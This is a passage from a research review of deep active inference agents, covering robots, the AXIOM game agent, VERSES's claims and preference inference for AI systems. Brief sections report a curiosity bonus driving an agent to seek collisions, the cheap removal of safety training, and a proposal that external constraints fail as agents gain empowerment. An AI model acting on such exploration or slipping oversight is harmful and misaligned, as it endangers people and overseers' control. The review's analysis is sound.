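*Deep Active Inference* (2017) combined these ideas in an agent that solved the mountain-car problem. *Scaling active inference* (2019) tackled tasks with more variables and reported that its agent needed about a tenth as much experience as reinforcement learning agents without a world model.

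Tschantz and colleagues then tested a fuller version on four tasks. Their agent trained several networks on different samples of its experience and treated disagreement between them as a sign that it had something to learn. For each decision, it sampled 700 plans of 30 steps, kept the best 70, and sampled new plans similar to those. It did this for seven rounds, considering 4,900 plans in all. Its objective, like the closely related expected free energy, rewarded information gain.

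| Task | Reward | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mountain car | Only at the goal | Optimal performance after one trial |
| Catching a ball in a cup | Only for a catch | About the same as the comparison agents, after around 20 episodes |
| Making a simulated two-legged body run or flip | Continuous | Well ahead of soft actor-critic after 100 episodes |
| Exploring a maze with a four-legged body | None | Covered much more of the maze than random movement |

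The mountain-car result is good evidence that the information term can help. An otherwise similar agent without the term usually failed to find the goal, and so did one that sought uncertain outcomes. In the cup task, random movements were enough to find the reward, so the term made little difference.

The running and flipping results are harder to interpret because soft actor-critic has no world model. Tschantz and colleagues note that reinforcement learning agents with a world model need far less experience than those without one, so the advantage may have come from the model rather than the free energy objective. All four tasks also let the agent see the true state of the world, so it didn't have to infer hidden states.

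Fountas and colleagues' agents did have to infer the state from images. In one task, which used the dSprites collection of simple pictures, the agent moved a shape to the correct side. The other task took place in Animal-AI, a three-dimensional world, where the agents could navigate towards rewards even when their vision was temporarily switched off. The researchers reported that the agents learned efficiently how their worlds worked and performed about as well as agents trained on reward.

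### The agent that kept choosing "down"

In *Deconstructing deep active inference* (2023), Champion, Grześ and colleagues called Fountas and colleagues' agent the most complete implementation so far, but they could not reproduce its training on Animal-AI. They decided to build an agent one part at a time to see which parts made it succeed or fail.

The experiments used the dSprites task, in which the agent has to move squares to the bottom left corner and ellipses and hearts to the bottom right. Its reward or penalty depends on where the shape crosses the bottom edge, and it loses a point if the shape has not crossed after 50 moves. Each agent trained for 500,000 steps. A deep Q-network, a standard reinforcement learning agent that learns how much reward each action leads to, collected a total reward of about 50,000. An agent acting at random collected about −7,000.

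The first version had only an encoder and a decoder, and learned to redraw the images but acted at random. Adding a transition network let it predict sequences of images well, though it still acted at random. The next versions added a critic to choose actions, combining five definitions of its objective with three ways of selecting an action. Only agents whose critic predicted reward alone solved the task.

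The agent that minimised expected free energy chose "down" almost every time. Its score was

G = KL[predicted next state ‖ state inferred from the next image] − ψ × reward

where ψ sets the weight of the reward. The textbook formula subtracts information gain, but this one adds the divergence, so an agent improves its score by choosing actions whose results it can already predict. The researchers had started from a standard definition and replaced a term they could not compute with the encoder's belief, which turned a bonus for learning into a penalty for being wrong.

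Once the agent had practised "down" a little more than the other actions, it could predict the results of "down" better, so it chose "down" again and learned even less about the alternatives. "Down" was also the best single action to repeat. Shapes start on the left as often as on the right, so an agent that always moves down earns zero on average, while one that repeats any other action usually runs out of time and loses a point.

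Adding just 1% of the divergence term sharply reduced the reward earned by agents that had already trained on reward alone for 200,000 steps. One alternative definition did reward a drop in uncertainty, as the textbook formula does, but no agent using it solved the task, and one crashed during training.

The full agent also had a policy network, and numerical errors crashed 14 of the agent's 15 versions. The remaining version maximised only reward and did no better than random, so the information term cannot explain every failure. The implementation probably caused some of the problems, and the researchers tested only one task.

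Champion and colleagues also examined the standard information term in a tiny model made of tables. When they made observations less informative, the term fell, as it should. But when they shifted the model's starting beliefs about states, the term fell even though the beliefs before and after an observation had moved further apart. That fall would discourage exploration. Because the term behaves correctly in some cases but not others, and published definitions differ, they left open what form it should take in deep agents.

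### From simulations to real robots

*Deep Active Inference with Diffusion Policy and Multiple Timescale World Model* (Yokozawa, Fujii and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of deep active inference on a small wheeled robot in a room of about 4.7 by 6.3 metres. The robot had to reach the place shown in a photograph. Many parts of the room looked alike because identical black chairs lined three walls, so the robot sometimes had to look around to find out where it was.

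They drove the robot by remote control for 100 minutes to collect training data. A diffusion policy, a network that turns random noise into plausible movements, generates eight possible paths. The world model predicts what the camera would see along each, and the robot follows the first half of the path with the lowest expected free energy.

| Method | Success rate | Collisions per trial |
|---|---|---|
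| Full agent | 75% | 0.81 |
| Same agent without information gain | 53% | 1.00 |
| FlowNav | 50% | 1.31 |
| NoMaD | 8% | 2.86 |

FlowNav and NoMaD are navigation systems that other researchers had trained elsewhere. They received maps of routes through the room, but only the active inference agent had trained its networks there, so the comparison favours that agent.

The comparison with and without information gain is fairer. When the robot started facing a wall of identical chairs, information gain raised successes from 5 to 14 out of 18. When it started with a distinctive view, it succeeded 13 times with information gain and 14 times without, and information gain raised collisions from 0.33 to 0.83 per trial. Looking around helped when the robot was lost, but otherwise it seems to have led mainly to more collisions. With unfamiliar stools in the room, the full agent's success rate fell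 to 37.5%.

In *Real-World Robot Control by Deep Active Inference*, Fujii and Murata (2025) worked with a robot arm that moves balls between a dish, a pot and a pan, and opens and closes the pot's lid. To reduce the computation needed for planning, they compressed the movements in human demonstrations into 64 "abstract actions", each lasting 50 time steps. A separate network predicts the result of each action directly. Scoring all 64 takes 2.37 milliseconds, compared with 71.8 milliseconds when predicting every time step.

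The arm succeeded in 70.7% of 164 trials, while a diffusion policy that acted without a world model succeeded in 24.4%. On CALVIN, a simulated benchmark, the gap was much smaller, with the active inference agent succeeding 37.5% of the time and the diffusion policy 34.8%. The active inference agent was much better at opening and closing drawers, but it never switched a light bulb on or off, which the diffusion policy did about half the time.

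The evidence for exploration was less convincing. In one test, the goal was to move a blue ball, but the robot could instead lift the pot's lid to check for a red one. It lifted the lid only after the researchers reduced the weight on its preferences by hand from 100 to 0.0001. Based on the reported scores, lifting the lid offered about 1.5 nats more information than moving the ball, and the two options would have tied at a weight of about 0.0015. The researchers did not test whether exploring helped the robot complete a task.

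Some robotics researchers use active inference without long neural network training. In *Mobile Manipulation with Active Inference for Long-Horizon Rearrangement Tasks*, Pezzato, Çatal and colleagues (2025) combined a high-level model that chooses between skills with a controller that carries them out. Without any offline training, their agent beat leading methods on three simulated object-rearrangement tasks.

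These robots show that active inference can work with camera images and real motors, but they are still small systems. The wheeled robot's world model has 164,608 parameters, while large language models have billions. The robot also takes about five seconds to choose each path, even with a powerful GPU.

### Where the ability to scale comes from

Millidge, who helped build some of the early deep active inference agents, later concluded that it was misguided to ask whether active inference scales. At its most abstract, the framework only treats goals as probabilities and actions as something to infer, so whether an agent scales depends on its generative model. Early agents were small because researchers built their models from tables, and agents grew when researchers switched to neural networks, which deep reinforcement learning already used.

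The robot experiments support this. Yokozawa and colleagues tested several versions of their agent, all of which minimised expected free energy. The success rate fell from 75% to 64% when they used a world model without separate fast and slow parts, and to 36% when they replaced the diffusion policy with a simpler generator of movements. When they tried the repeated sampling method that Tschantz and colleagues had used, the robot failed in all nine trials.

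Millidge also sees promise in structured models that learn by better methods than standard neural training. One example is AXIOM, an agent that learns to play simple games without neural networks. When agents do use neural networks to scale, it is difficult to understand what those networks have learned.

### How much can people still read?

In most of these agents, the preference distribution is still very short and separate from the networks. Tschantz and colleagues' agent prefers high reward, while the robots' preferences are photographs, which carry more information. A user can give the wheeled robot a new photograph without retraining it, whereas a policy trained on one fixed reward would usually need more training for a new goal.

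But a photograph is easier for a person to understand than the preference the robot derives from it. Fujii and Murata's arm compares images pixel by pixel and penalises the squared differences. Suppose a ball covers 25 of the 5,120 pixels, and brightness runs from 0 to 1. A ball in the wrong place changes about 50 pixels, 25 where it should be and 25 where it is. If each changes by 0.5, the penalty is 12.5 before weighting. Dimming the whole image by 0.05 gives a penalty of 12.8. An arm that could reach the light switch might therefore gain as much from adjusting the lights as from moving the ball, though anyone looking at the photograph would assume the goal was about the ball.

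Yokozawa and colleagues train another network to estimate how far apart two views are, instead of comparing pixels. This is closer to what they mean by reaching a place, but it makes the preference harder to inspect, and they found that the network's estimates were sometimes unreliable where parts of the room looked alike. The weight on the goal also follows a fixed schedule, rising from about 0.09 at the first decision to 1.5 at the tenth and 3 by the twentieth. A robot that is still lost after 20 decisions therefore puts much less relative weight on finding out where it is than it did at the start, and there is no basis for this change in either the photograph or the theory.

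Other networks can influence behaviour as much as the preferences do. The wheeled robot can only choose between the eight paths its diffusion policy proposes, and that network learned from a person's driving. When the robot needed to recover from a bad move, the network sometimes proposed paths typical of its training data. In Champion and colleagues' experiment, the preferences favoured moving shapes to the correct corners and did not favour the action "down". To find out what had gone wrong, the researchers had to record the agent's choices, run 5,000 examples through the transition network and compare the networks layer by layer. By contrast, Torresan and colleagues could diagnose their grid agents by splitting each plan's score into its parts.

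Active inference agents that use neural networks keep some transparency. People can display the images a robot predicts for each plan and see how much of the plan's score comes from information and how much from the goal. Yokozawa and colleagues used this to show that their robot turned away from a row of chairs because it predicted it would gain more information that way. They also found that the slow part of its world model traced a closed loop as the robot drove around the room, although nobody had labelled its position. Model-based reinforcement learning agents allow similar inspection.

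The imagined images can also reveal mistakes. Fujii and Murata's model once predicted red balls on both the dish and the pan when the scene contained only a blue one. In many of the arm's failed trials, the goal was clear, but the robot closed its gripper on nothing and finished the movement because its model predicted that the ball would end up in the right place.

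## How well have active inference agents performed?

The strongest evidence that active inference can compete with deep reinforcement learning comes from AXIOM, an agent that learns simple video games without neural networks. In *AXIOM* (Heins, Van de Maele and colleagues, 2025), the agent had 10,000 steps to learn each of ten games, and it outscored two leading deep learning agents on six of them. Thirteen of the paper's 14 authors, including Friston, worked at VERSES, the company whose AI lab also proposed the network of agents that share beliefs.

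Earlier active inference agents mostly handled one small task each, using a model hand-designed for that task. AXIOM played all ten games with the same design and settings.

### How AXIOM works

AXIOM assumes from the start that the screen shows separate objects, that objects of the same kind behave alike, and that an object moves in a simple way until something happens to it. It consists of four mixture models. A mixture model represents data as a set of clusters, each with its own probability distribution, and computes which cluster a new data point probably belongs to.

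- The slot mixture model finds the objects. It assigns each of the screen's 33,600 pixels to one of up to 32 slots, according to the pixel's colour and position.
- The identity mixture model sorts the objects into types by colour and shape, so whatever AXIOM learns about one red car applies to every other red car.
- The transition mixture model is a shared library of movements, such as "ball in free flight" or "paddle moving left". Each is a linear formula that predicts an object's next position and speed from its current ones.
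- The recurrent mixture model handles interactions. From an object's type, position and speed, the object nearest to it and the player's action, it predicts which movement comes next and what reward the game will give.

When a ball nears a paddle, for example, the recurrent model predicts a switch from the movement "falling" to the movement "flying back up".

AXIOM adds clusters as it plays. When something happens, it scores how well its best existing cluster predicts the event, using log probability density. The threshold for interactions is −10, so an event that scores −4 joins the existing cluster, while one that scores −15 starts a new cluster. This lets AXIOM learn from a single event, such as a collision, after which it has a cluster that predicts a punishment for colliding.

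However, AXIOM can end up with a separate cluster for every spot where it missed the ball. Every 500 steps, it therefore looks for similar clusters in the recurrent model and merges two if the simpler model does at least as well on data that AXIOM has generated itself. Merging turns several misses at different points into a general rule that missing the ball anywhere along the bottom of the screen is bad.

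To choose an action, AXIOM samples 512 plans of 32 steps each. About half are random, and most of the others resemble plans that recently did well. It imagines each plan three times, carries out the first action of the best one and then plans again. With a discount for later steps, a plan's score is the sum over its steps of

predicted reward + 0.1 × information gain

The information here is what AXIOM would learn about its own model of interactions, which Torresan and colleagues call novelty. (The paper's main formula for expected free energy has the opposite sign on this term and would penalise learning, but the planning procedure and the results both show a bonus.)

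### Where AXIOM's goal comes from

Each game gives a reward of 1 for a success, such as catching a piece of fruit, and −1 for a failure, such as hitting a pipe. AXIOM learns to predict these rewards and looks for plans that earn high rewards. Its goal therefore comes from the game, and it would have learned to hit the pipes if the researchers had swapped the rewards. Other agents that treat reward as something they observe also get their goals from the game.

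The planner's weight of 0.1 on information has the same effect as setting β to 10 in a preference distribution. A reward of 1 would then have a preferred probability of 99.995%, leaving almost no probability for rewards of 0 or −1.

AXIOM's predictions are easy to inspect. Heins and colleagues plotted its clusters on the screen, coloured green where it predicted reward and red where it predicted punishment. In Impact, a version of the arcade game *Breakout*, a red cluster along the bottom shows that AXIOM predicts punishment for missing the ball. Few deep learning agents provide a map like this, though it shows only where AXIOM predicts reward, not why the game gives it.

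### The results on Gameworld 10k

Heins and colleagues created the ten games, with help from a large language model, and called the set Gameworld 10k. They compared AXIOM with BBF, which learns which actions bring reward but doesn't model the world, and DreamerV3, which uses neural networks to learn a world model. Both are among the deep learning agents that need the least experience. The table gives the total reward over 10,000 steps, averaged over ten runs, with the standard deviation between runs. The last column is for a version of AXIOM without the information bonus.

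| Game | What the player does | AXIOM | BBF | DreamerV3 | AXIOM without information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviate | Flies a bird between pipes | −90 ± 19 | −90 ± 5 | −114 ± 20 | −71 ± 16 |
| Bounce | Plays *Pong* against an opponent | 27 ± 13 | −1 ± 15 | 14 ± 16 | 8 ± 19 |
| Cross | Crosses a road with eight lanes | −68 ± 36 | −48 ± 7 | −27 ± 8 | −7 ± 3 |
| Drive | Changes lanes to avoid other cars | −49 ± 4 | −37 ± 6 | −45 ± 6 | −32 ± 2 |
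| Explode | Catches falling bombs in a bucket | 180 ± 30 | 101 ± 13 | 35 ± 59 | 190 ± 16 |
| Fruits | Catches fruit and dodges rocks | 182 ± 21 | 86 ± 15 | 60 ± 7 | 200 ± 20 |
| Gold | Collects coins and avoids dogs | 190 ± 18 | −26 ± 12 | −21 ± 10 | 207 ± 17 |
| Hunt | Collects moving items and avoids obstacles | 206 ± 20 | 4 ± 12 | 6 ± 9 | 216 ± 11 |
| Impact | Breaks bricks with a ball | 189 ± 45 | 122 ± 20 | 168 ± 83 | 181 ± 72 |
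| Jump | Jumps over obstacles while running | −55 ± 9 | −96 ± 17 | −55 ± 17 | −43 ± 26 |

AXIOM outscored BBF and DreamerV3 by a very large margin on Gold and Hunt, where those two had learned almost nothing by the end, and by a large margin on Explode and Fruits. Its lead on Impact was small compared with the variation between runs. It tied with BBF on Aviate and with DreamerV3 on Jump. Heins and colleagues write that AXIOM did better than or about as well as both in every game, but their own figures show it in last place on Cross and Drive.

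The deep learning agents also played Gold and Hunt for 100,000 steps. On Hunt, BBF eventually matched the level that AXIOM had reached with a tenth of the experience, while DreamerV3 still made no measurable progress. On Gold, both improved but levelled off below AXIOM. DreamerV3's failure on a game as simple as Hunt may mean that its settings did not suit the game. The deep learning agents also received smaller images, with between a fifth and just over a quarter as many pixels as AXIOM's, in line with how their developers had used them.

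AXIOM is much smaller than BBF and DreamerV3. It has 0.3 to 1.6 million parameters, depending on the game, compared with 6.5 million for BBF and 420 million for DreamerV3. Updating its model takes 18 milliseconds per step, compared with 135 for BBF and 221 for DreamerV3. But AXIOM also takes 252 to 534 milliseconds to plan, which BBF does not do. Heins and colleagues say that AXIOM and BBF each take about 30 minutes to train on a game. But their per-step figures imply about 90 minutes for AXIOM at full planning effort, which is still about half of DreamerV3's time. They found no significant loss of performance when AXIOM considered only 64 plans, so it could run faster.

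### AXIOM usually scored higher without curiosity

Removing the information bonus raised AXIOM's average score in eight of the ten games. Many of the gains are smaller than the variation between runs, but the effect on Cross was large. AXIOM cannot predict collisions at first, which makes them informative, so the bonus led it to walk into cars repeatedly. Without the bonus, it hit a few cars and then stopped trying to cross. An agent that never left the bottom of the screen would presumably score about zero, which is better than every agent in the table, so a good score on Cross doesn't show that an agent can cross the road.

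This behaviour also matters for safety, because AXIOM's uncertainty about collisions made it seek them out rather than act cautiously. In a game, an agent loses a point for each collision, but a delivery robot with a similar bonus could have a reason to bump into several people to learn what happens.

Merging clusters made the problem on Cross worse. Once AXIOM had merged its safe moves up the screen into a single familiar cluster, it expected to learn little from the far side of the road, but it still expected to learn from each type of car. Switching merging off improved the score on Cross from −68 to −34. On Gold and Hunt, where the player can move freely around the screen, switching it off cut the score from 190 to 45 on Gold and from 206 to 48 on Hunt, because AXIOM then had to learn about each part of the screen separately.

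Heins and colleagues point out that the bonus matters mainly at the beginning. On Explode, it drove AXIOM's behaviour for only the first few hundred steps. Total reward over all steps also reflects the reward lost to exploring, and exploring helps little in games this simple. They expect the bonus to be more useful where rewards are hard to find, as it was in Tschantz and colleagues' mountain-car experiment.

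The version without the information bonus beat both deep learning agents on all ten games except Bounce. AXIOM's advantage on this benchmark therefore came from its model of objects, and the bonus mostly reduced its score.

### A benchmark that suits the agent

The same team designed AXIOM and its benchmark, Gameworld 10k, and the benchmark suits the agent well. Every object in the games is a simple shape in a single colour, so AXIOM can easily find objects by grouping pixels by colour and position. A person in a patterned shirt, or a cup half hidden behind a plate, would be much harder to find this way. The objects also move along smooth paths and interact only occasionally, as AXIOM's other three models assume.

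The researchers made these choices to test how quickly an agent learns the way things move and interact, without also testing its vision. They acknowledge that they have not used AXIOM on the complicated control tasks common in reinforcement learning, and that its basic assumptions are "engineered rather than discovered autonomously". They hope that future versions will learn such assumptions from data, and suggest Atari games and *Minecraft* as later targets.

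In one test, giving AXIOM more built-in knowledge raised its score in nine of the ten games. AXIOM normally learns how close two objects must be before they affect each other. Here the researchers fixed that distance in advance, but they had to tune it for each game. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of deep learning, has praised VERSES for being willing to build such knowledge into its models. Comparing AXIOM with agents that start without such knowledge partly measures how good the designers' assumptions are.

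Built-in structure can also make an agent easier to correct. Halfway through some runs, Heins and colleagues changed the colour of every object. AXIOM treated the recoloured objects as new types and had to learn about them again, so its score often fell before it recovered. The researchers knew which numbers in the model represented colour, so they could make AXIOM identify objects by shape alone. This removed the drop in score on Explode but did not help on Hunt or Fruits, where good and bad objects have the same shape. The colour change did not affect BBF's performance, possibly because BBF had not yet learned much.

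### VERSES's other claims and the outside check

VERSES made broader claims in its publicity. In the title of a post on its *Featured Content* page, the company promises "Human-Level Atari Gameplay" through active inference and built-in assumptions about objects. It also advertised AXIOM's results as a victory over DreamerV3 in an "Atari Challenge". Gameworld 10k takes ideas from Atari games but includes no actual Atari games, and the AXIOM paper leaves Atari to future work, so AXIOM's published results cannot support a claim about Atari.

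VERSES bases its robotics claim on an object-rearrangement agent built by Pezzato and colleagues, several of whom also worked on AXIOM. They tested it in Habitat, Meta's simulator of home environments, and VERSES emphasised that it needed no pre-training. This saves training, but the designers have to supply much of the knowledge that the agent would otherwise learn. VERSES's own researchers also ran these tests, and a simulated kitchen leaves out many of the difficulties of a real one.

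VERSES cites a report from the consultancy Soothsayer Analytics as outside confirmation of AXIOM's results. For the report, *Verses' AXIOM*, Deshpande, Chauhan and Agrawal (2025) ran AXIOM and DreamerV3 ten times on each of the ten games. They call their work an independent validation, but Agrawal was a research assistant at VERSES, and they do not say who paid for it.

Their scores closely match the original ones. For example, AXIOM scored 190 on Gold and 209 on Hunt, while DreamerV3 scored −18 and 3. DreamerV3 scored higher on Cross, Drive and Impact. AXIOM took about 475 milliseconds per step on average, less than half as long as DreamerV3, but a full run still lasted about 80 minutes. Its performance leveled off within 2,950 steps on seven games and within 5,800 on the other three.

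This is evidence that AXIOM's scores were not a fluke or a reporting error. But Deshpande and colleagues left out BBF and used the same games, which AXIOM's designers had built for it, so they did not test whether AXIOM works on anything else.

### What deep learning agents can do now

A fairer test would use unfamiliar games that someone else designed. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the non-profit ARC Prize, comes close. It consists of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, so a player has to explore, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. The games require only the kind of basic knowledge that AXIOM's designers tried to build in, such as how objects behave. VERSES said Gameworld 10k had a "direct, strong relevance" to solving ARC-AGI-3, and Quartr's *VERSES (VERS) Status update summary* reports that the company was applying its technology to the challenge. VERSES does not appear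 to have published a score.

Another company, AIX Global Innovations, has claimed success with Seed IQ, a system it describes as drawing on active inference. According to the company's *ARC AGI BENCHMARK*, in March 2026 Seed IQ completed all 20 levels of the three games available before the official launch, using 536 actions. The company cites an unverified leaderboard. The games were also open to every developer, so the result does not show how Seed IQ would handle games its makers had never seen.

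Deep learning agents have since come close to a perfect score on games that ARC Prize does not fully release. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize reports that GPT-6 Astra, a 2026 OpenAI model, scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to write, and 99.9% when it could also keep its internal reasoning from one step to the next. When it kept its reasoning, it used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels, and about half as many per level on average.

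GPT-6 Astra learned the rules of new games in fewer actions than people needed, though nobody built a model of objects into it by hand. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI at this kind of learning. The result undercuts the main argument for AXIOM, which is that deep learning needs far more experience than people do because it lacks their basic assumptions about objects.

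But the two agents are efficient in different ways. GPT-6 Astra was trained on an enormous amount of data before its first puzzle, and its two test runs cost about $26,000 and $19,000. AXIOM starts each game untrained, has about a million parameters and runs on a single graphics processor. AXIOM's kind of efficiency could matter more for a small device that has to learn one simple task on its own. Neither benchmark resembles a hospital or an office, and ARC Prize stresses that its games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike most of the real world.

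Smaller deep learning agents also do well. In the first round of an open ARC-AGI-3 contest, agents built on Gemma, a Google language model that anyone can download, took second and third place. According to ARC Prize, the third-place agent had a setting that made it choose safe or reversible moves when unsure, but this setting was off in its best run.

In Gameworld 10k, AXIOM gets feedback on how well it has done after every step, whereas ARC-AGI-3 gives feedback much less often, so an agent has to guess what counts as winning. AXIOM can make such guesses only by predicting reward, and until it earned its first reward, it would have only the information bonus to guide it. Heins and colleagues expect the bonus to help in this kind of game, so testing AXIOM on ARC-AGI-3 would have been informative even if it had scored badly.

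AXIOM's clearest remaining advantage is that people can read its model. An inspector can plot all of its clusters on the screen and change what they depend on, as the researchers did with colour. GPT-6 Astra's notes are partly readable, because it writes down objects, rules and plans in a compact code of its own, but it did much better when it could also retain reasoning that ARC Prize cannot see. Nobody has shown that inspecting and editing a model as people can with AXIOM would still be practical for one large enough to match GPT-6 Astra.

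### The end of VERSES's AI work

On June 18, 2026, VERSES (2026) announced that it would stop all AI research and development. The board cited the company's limited capital, conditions in the capital markets, the state of its product and the time it would take to earn revenue. David Scott, the interim chief executive, said the company had spent four months trying to raise money, merge with a partner or sell assets, without closing a deal. The president and the chief technology officer resigned over disagreements with the board, including about unpaid wages. Friston resigned as chief science officer, and the company gave no reason.

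The failure is stronger evidence about VERSES than about active inference. A company's finances don't reliably show whether its technology works, and the announcement did not change AXIOM's scores on Gameworld 10k. The board did mention the state of the product, but a scientifically promising method can still be years away from something customers will buy.

The lack of published results on harder tests is more informative. VERSES had a little over a year between publishing AXIOM and closing its research, and it was urgently looking for investors for at least part of that time. A good score on ARC-AGI-3 or a standard set of Atari games would have helped it raise money. It apparently published neither, which suggests that AXIOM was not ready for those tests, although a shortage of staff or money could also explain it.

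AXIOM drew praise from outside VERSES. François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI benchmarks, called the work "very original" in comments to *WIRED*. TipRanks' *VERSES announces third party recognition for digital brain* reproduces his comments from a company press release. Maxwell Ramstead, who co-wrote VERSES's white paper and later co-founded Noumenal Labs, is a proponent of the underlying theory, the free energy principle, but is more reserved about its results. In the abstract for his September 2026 talk at the University of Twente, *Philosophy Colloquium Lecture* (2026), he calls the principle potentially very useful but says that in some respects it "has yet to live up to the hype".

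The closure is a practical setback for the field because VERSES employed nearly everyone who built AXIOM. The code for the agent and the games is public, so other researchers could still test AXIOM on games that its designers did not write.

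## Can the framework identify the goals of AI systems built in other ways?

Active inference could help with alignment even if nobody used it to build another agent. Researchers could use it to describe an existing AI system by looking for the generative model and preferences that best explain the system's behavior. This would be most useful for systems such as language models, which have no table of preferences that researchers can read.

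### Fitting a model to behaviour

Computational psychiatrists do something similar with patients. They start with a model of an agent that has some unknown numbers, such as the strength of its preferences. They give the model the same observations the patient had, calculate the probability it gives each of the patient's choices, and adjust the unknown numbers to make those choices as probable as possible. Suppose a patient turns left in 8 of 10 trials. A model that gives "left" a 50% chance each time assigns that sequence of choices a probability of about 0.001, while one that gives it an 80% chance assigns about 0.007 and so fits much better. The psychiatrists then use the preferences in the best-fitting model as their estimate of the patient's.

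Wei, McDonald and colleagues (2023), in *An Active Inference Model of Car Following*, applied the method to 1,254 recordings of drivers following another car on a Chinese highway. Their model learned from the recordings how drivers expect traffic to change, how the hidden states relate to what drivers see, and which states drivers prefer. It predicted the drivers' acceleration significantly better than a standard rule-based model, and matched two neural networks in three of four evaluations. The researchers could also plot what it had learned and use the plots to correct some of its errors. But a driver may keep a long gap because they like having space or because they expect the car in front to brake, so a model can predict the gap accurately while being wrong about the reason for it.

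### Phenotyping an agent in a maze

In *Active Inference: A Method for Phenotyping Agency in AI Systems?*, Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026) propose extending the psychiatrists' method to AI systems of any design. They define agency as acting on beliefs and desires in a way that follows rationally from a model of the world and that an observer can explain. They measure it by empowerment, the agent's control over what it observes next.

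They calculated this for one agent they had built themselves, in a simplified T-maze with cheese in one arm and a shock in the other. The agent can go left, right or to the cue, but it cannot leave an arm once it has entered.

| Situation | Options the agent can tell apart | Empowerment | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 2, because left and right each offer a 50/50 chance of cheese or shock | 1 bit | Intermediate agency |
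| Stuck in an arm | 1, because every action has the same result | 0 bits | Low agency |
| After visiting the cue | 3 | 1.585 bits | High agency |

The calculation shows that information can give an agent more control, but it doesn't show what the agent wants. This version of empowerment ignores preferences, so an agent that liked shocks would get the same three scores. The researchers also consider a version that includes preferences, but an agent that loves cheese always scores zero on it because it always makes the same choices.

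All three labels apply to the same agent at different points in the maze, so they describe its situation more than its character. The scores also depend on how the researchers divide observations. In the usual software version of the maze, which reports position, reward and context separately, empowerment is already at its maximum at the start.

Wilson and colleagues conclude that external constraints will stop working as agents gain empowerment, so people will have to govern them by influencing their preferences. The experiment did not test any form of governance. It also did not fit a model to the behaviour of another AI system, so the analogy with psychiatry remains a proposal.

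### Language models as partial active inference agents

Kulveit and Hadshar (2023) argue in *Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs* that language models already have much of what an active inference agent needs. During training, a model takes in text as sensory input and adjusts its parameters to reduce its prediction errors. Its outputs are actions, because people publish them, learn from them and carry out the plans they contain. But the model lacks a fast loop from its outputs back to its inputs. Its parameters can reflect the effects of its actions only if those effects appear in later training data.

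Filan objected that the loop is already closed, since a language model reads each word it produces. Kulveit agreed that it is closed while the model runs, but compared this to a short-term memory that is never stored. *Predictive Minds* (Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov, 2023) lists three ways to close the loop more fully, ordered from loosest to tightest. Developers could train new models on web pages that contain old models' outputs, fine-tune models on their conversations with users, or update a model continuously as it works.

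They expect a tighter loop to make the model more self-aware. Someone who could see the world only through dozens of security cameras might struggle to work out which person on the screens was her, but she could find out quickly by waving. They also expect the model to increasingly change the world to match its own predictions. For example, if a model finds a good way to explain a formula, users could learn the explanation and repeat it in papers and blogs, and the next round of training would then reinforce whatever produced it.

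Kulveit and Hadshar call the claim that outputs are actions "borderline obvious", but they label these two effects speculative and say the pull does not require the model to want anything. Their example supports that caution, because in ordinary next-word training the text is fixed before training starts, so training does not reward a model for having made the text easier to predict. The process favours whatever spreads and gets copied, which is a much weaker tendency than choosing actions to make predictions come true.

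The argument also leaves open where a language model's goals would come from. Kulveit told Filan that a model trained only to predict text has no equivalent of the fixed priors that give animals their goals. Later training partly supplies such priors by fixing the model's beliefs about what a helpful assistant would say. Filan doubted that these priors could be very deep, since people can remove a large model's safety training for less than $100.

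### What has happened since models became agents

Language models now run commands, see the results and choose their next step, so the loop between their actions and observations is much tighter while they work. Developers also train them on the results of their actions, usually by rewarding success at a task. Kulveit and Hadshar predicted a tendency to change the world that would appear without such a reward. This is now harder to test, because a model that changes the world to complete a task may be doing so because of the reward.

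No published experiment appears to have isolated this effect. A fair test could start with two copies of a model and train only one of them on people's replies to its own outputs, with no reward for either. If the prediction is right, that copy should start to steer conversations towards replies it can predict, for example by asking more yes-or-no questions.

The indirect evidence is mixed. Kulveit pointed out that models from many companies have called themselves ChatGPT, as one would expect if models learn what they are from text about earlier models. But a model that simply repeats common phrases would make the same mistake.

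*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a model trained to predict how computer environments respond to actions. When it later worked as an agent, it often simulated the result of a command before running it and changed its plan accordingly. The training raised the accuracy of its explicit predictions from 69.9% to 78.3%. This way of planning resembles model-based reinforcement learning as much as it resembles active inference.

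In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (2026), researchers placed solutions to tasks in AI agents' environments, and the agents often found these solutions but ignored them. This clearly departs from active inference, in which an agent would score its plans again after such a discovery. More reasoning, different tools and better prompts helped but did not eliminate the problem. The paper calls the agents "open-loop sequence generators" that look up information they expect but do not use it to revise their strategy. The study dates from April, and newer models may do better.

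*Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026) argues that a curious agent must try to predict how its environment will respond to its actions, so the variety of a model's outputs is not enough to show that it is curious. In open-ended work, the agent also has to decide what is worth predicting.

### Why does the robot go left?

Suppose an observer watches the delivery robot at a fork in the corridor and sees it go left 80% of the time. One wing contains the charging dock, and entering either wing would show the robot which one. Information gain is therefore the same for both directions and cancels out. If b is the robot's belief that the dock is on the left, c is its preference for having power, and precision is 1, then

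ln(P(left) / P(right)) = (2b − 1) × ln(c / (1 − c))

The observer knows only the value of the left-hand side, and many pairs of b and c are consistent with that value. The robot may also prefer being in the left wing for its own sake, which the last row represents as a separate preference of 0.8.

| Possible explanation | Belief that the dock is on the left | Preference for power | Goes left now | Goes left after seeing the dock on the right |
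|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants power mildly and is sure where it is | 1.00 | 0.80 | 80% | 20% |
| Wants power more and is fairly sure | 0.82 | 0.90 | 80% | 10% |
| Wants power very much but is unsure | 0.65 | 0.99 | 80% | 1% |
| Avoids power and thinks it is on the right | 0.18 | 0.10 | 80% | 90% |
| Likes the left wing | Any | 0.50 (indifferent) | 80% | 80% |

Watching the robot for longer would not help the observer tell the five versions apart, because they would all keep going left 80% of the time. Showing the robot that the dock is on the right would immediately distinguish them, because the observer would then know what the robot believes. But this works only if the robot believes what it sees and the observer knows the robot's precision. A robot with a preference of 0.75 and a precision of 2 would behave exactly like the one in the second row, before and after seeing the dock.

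### Further data and assumptions

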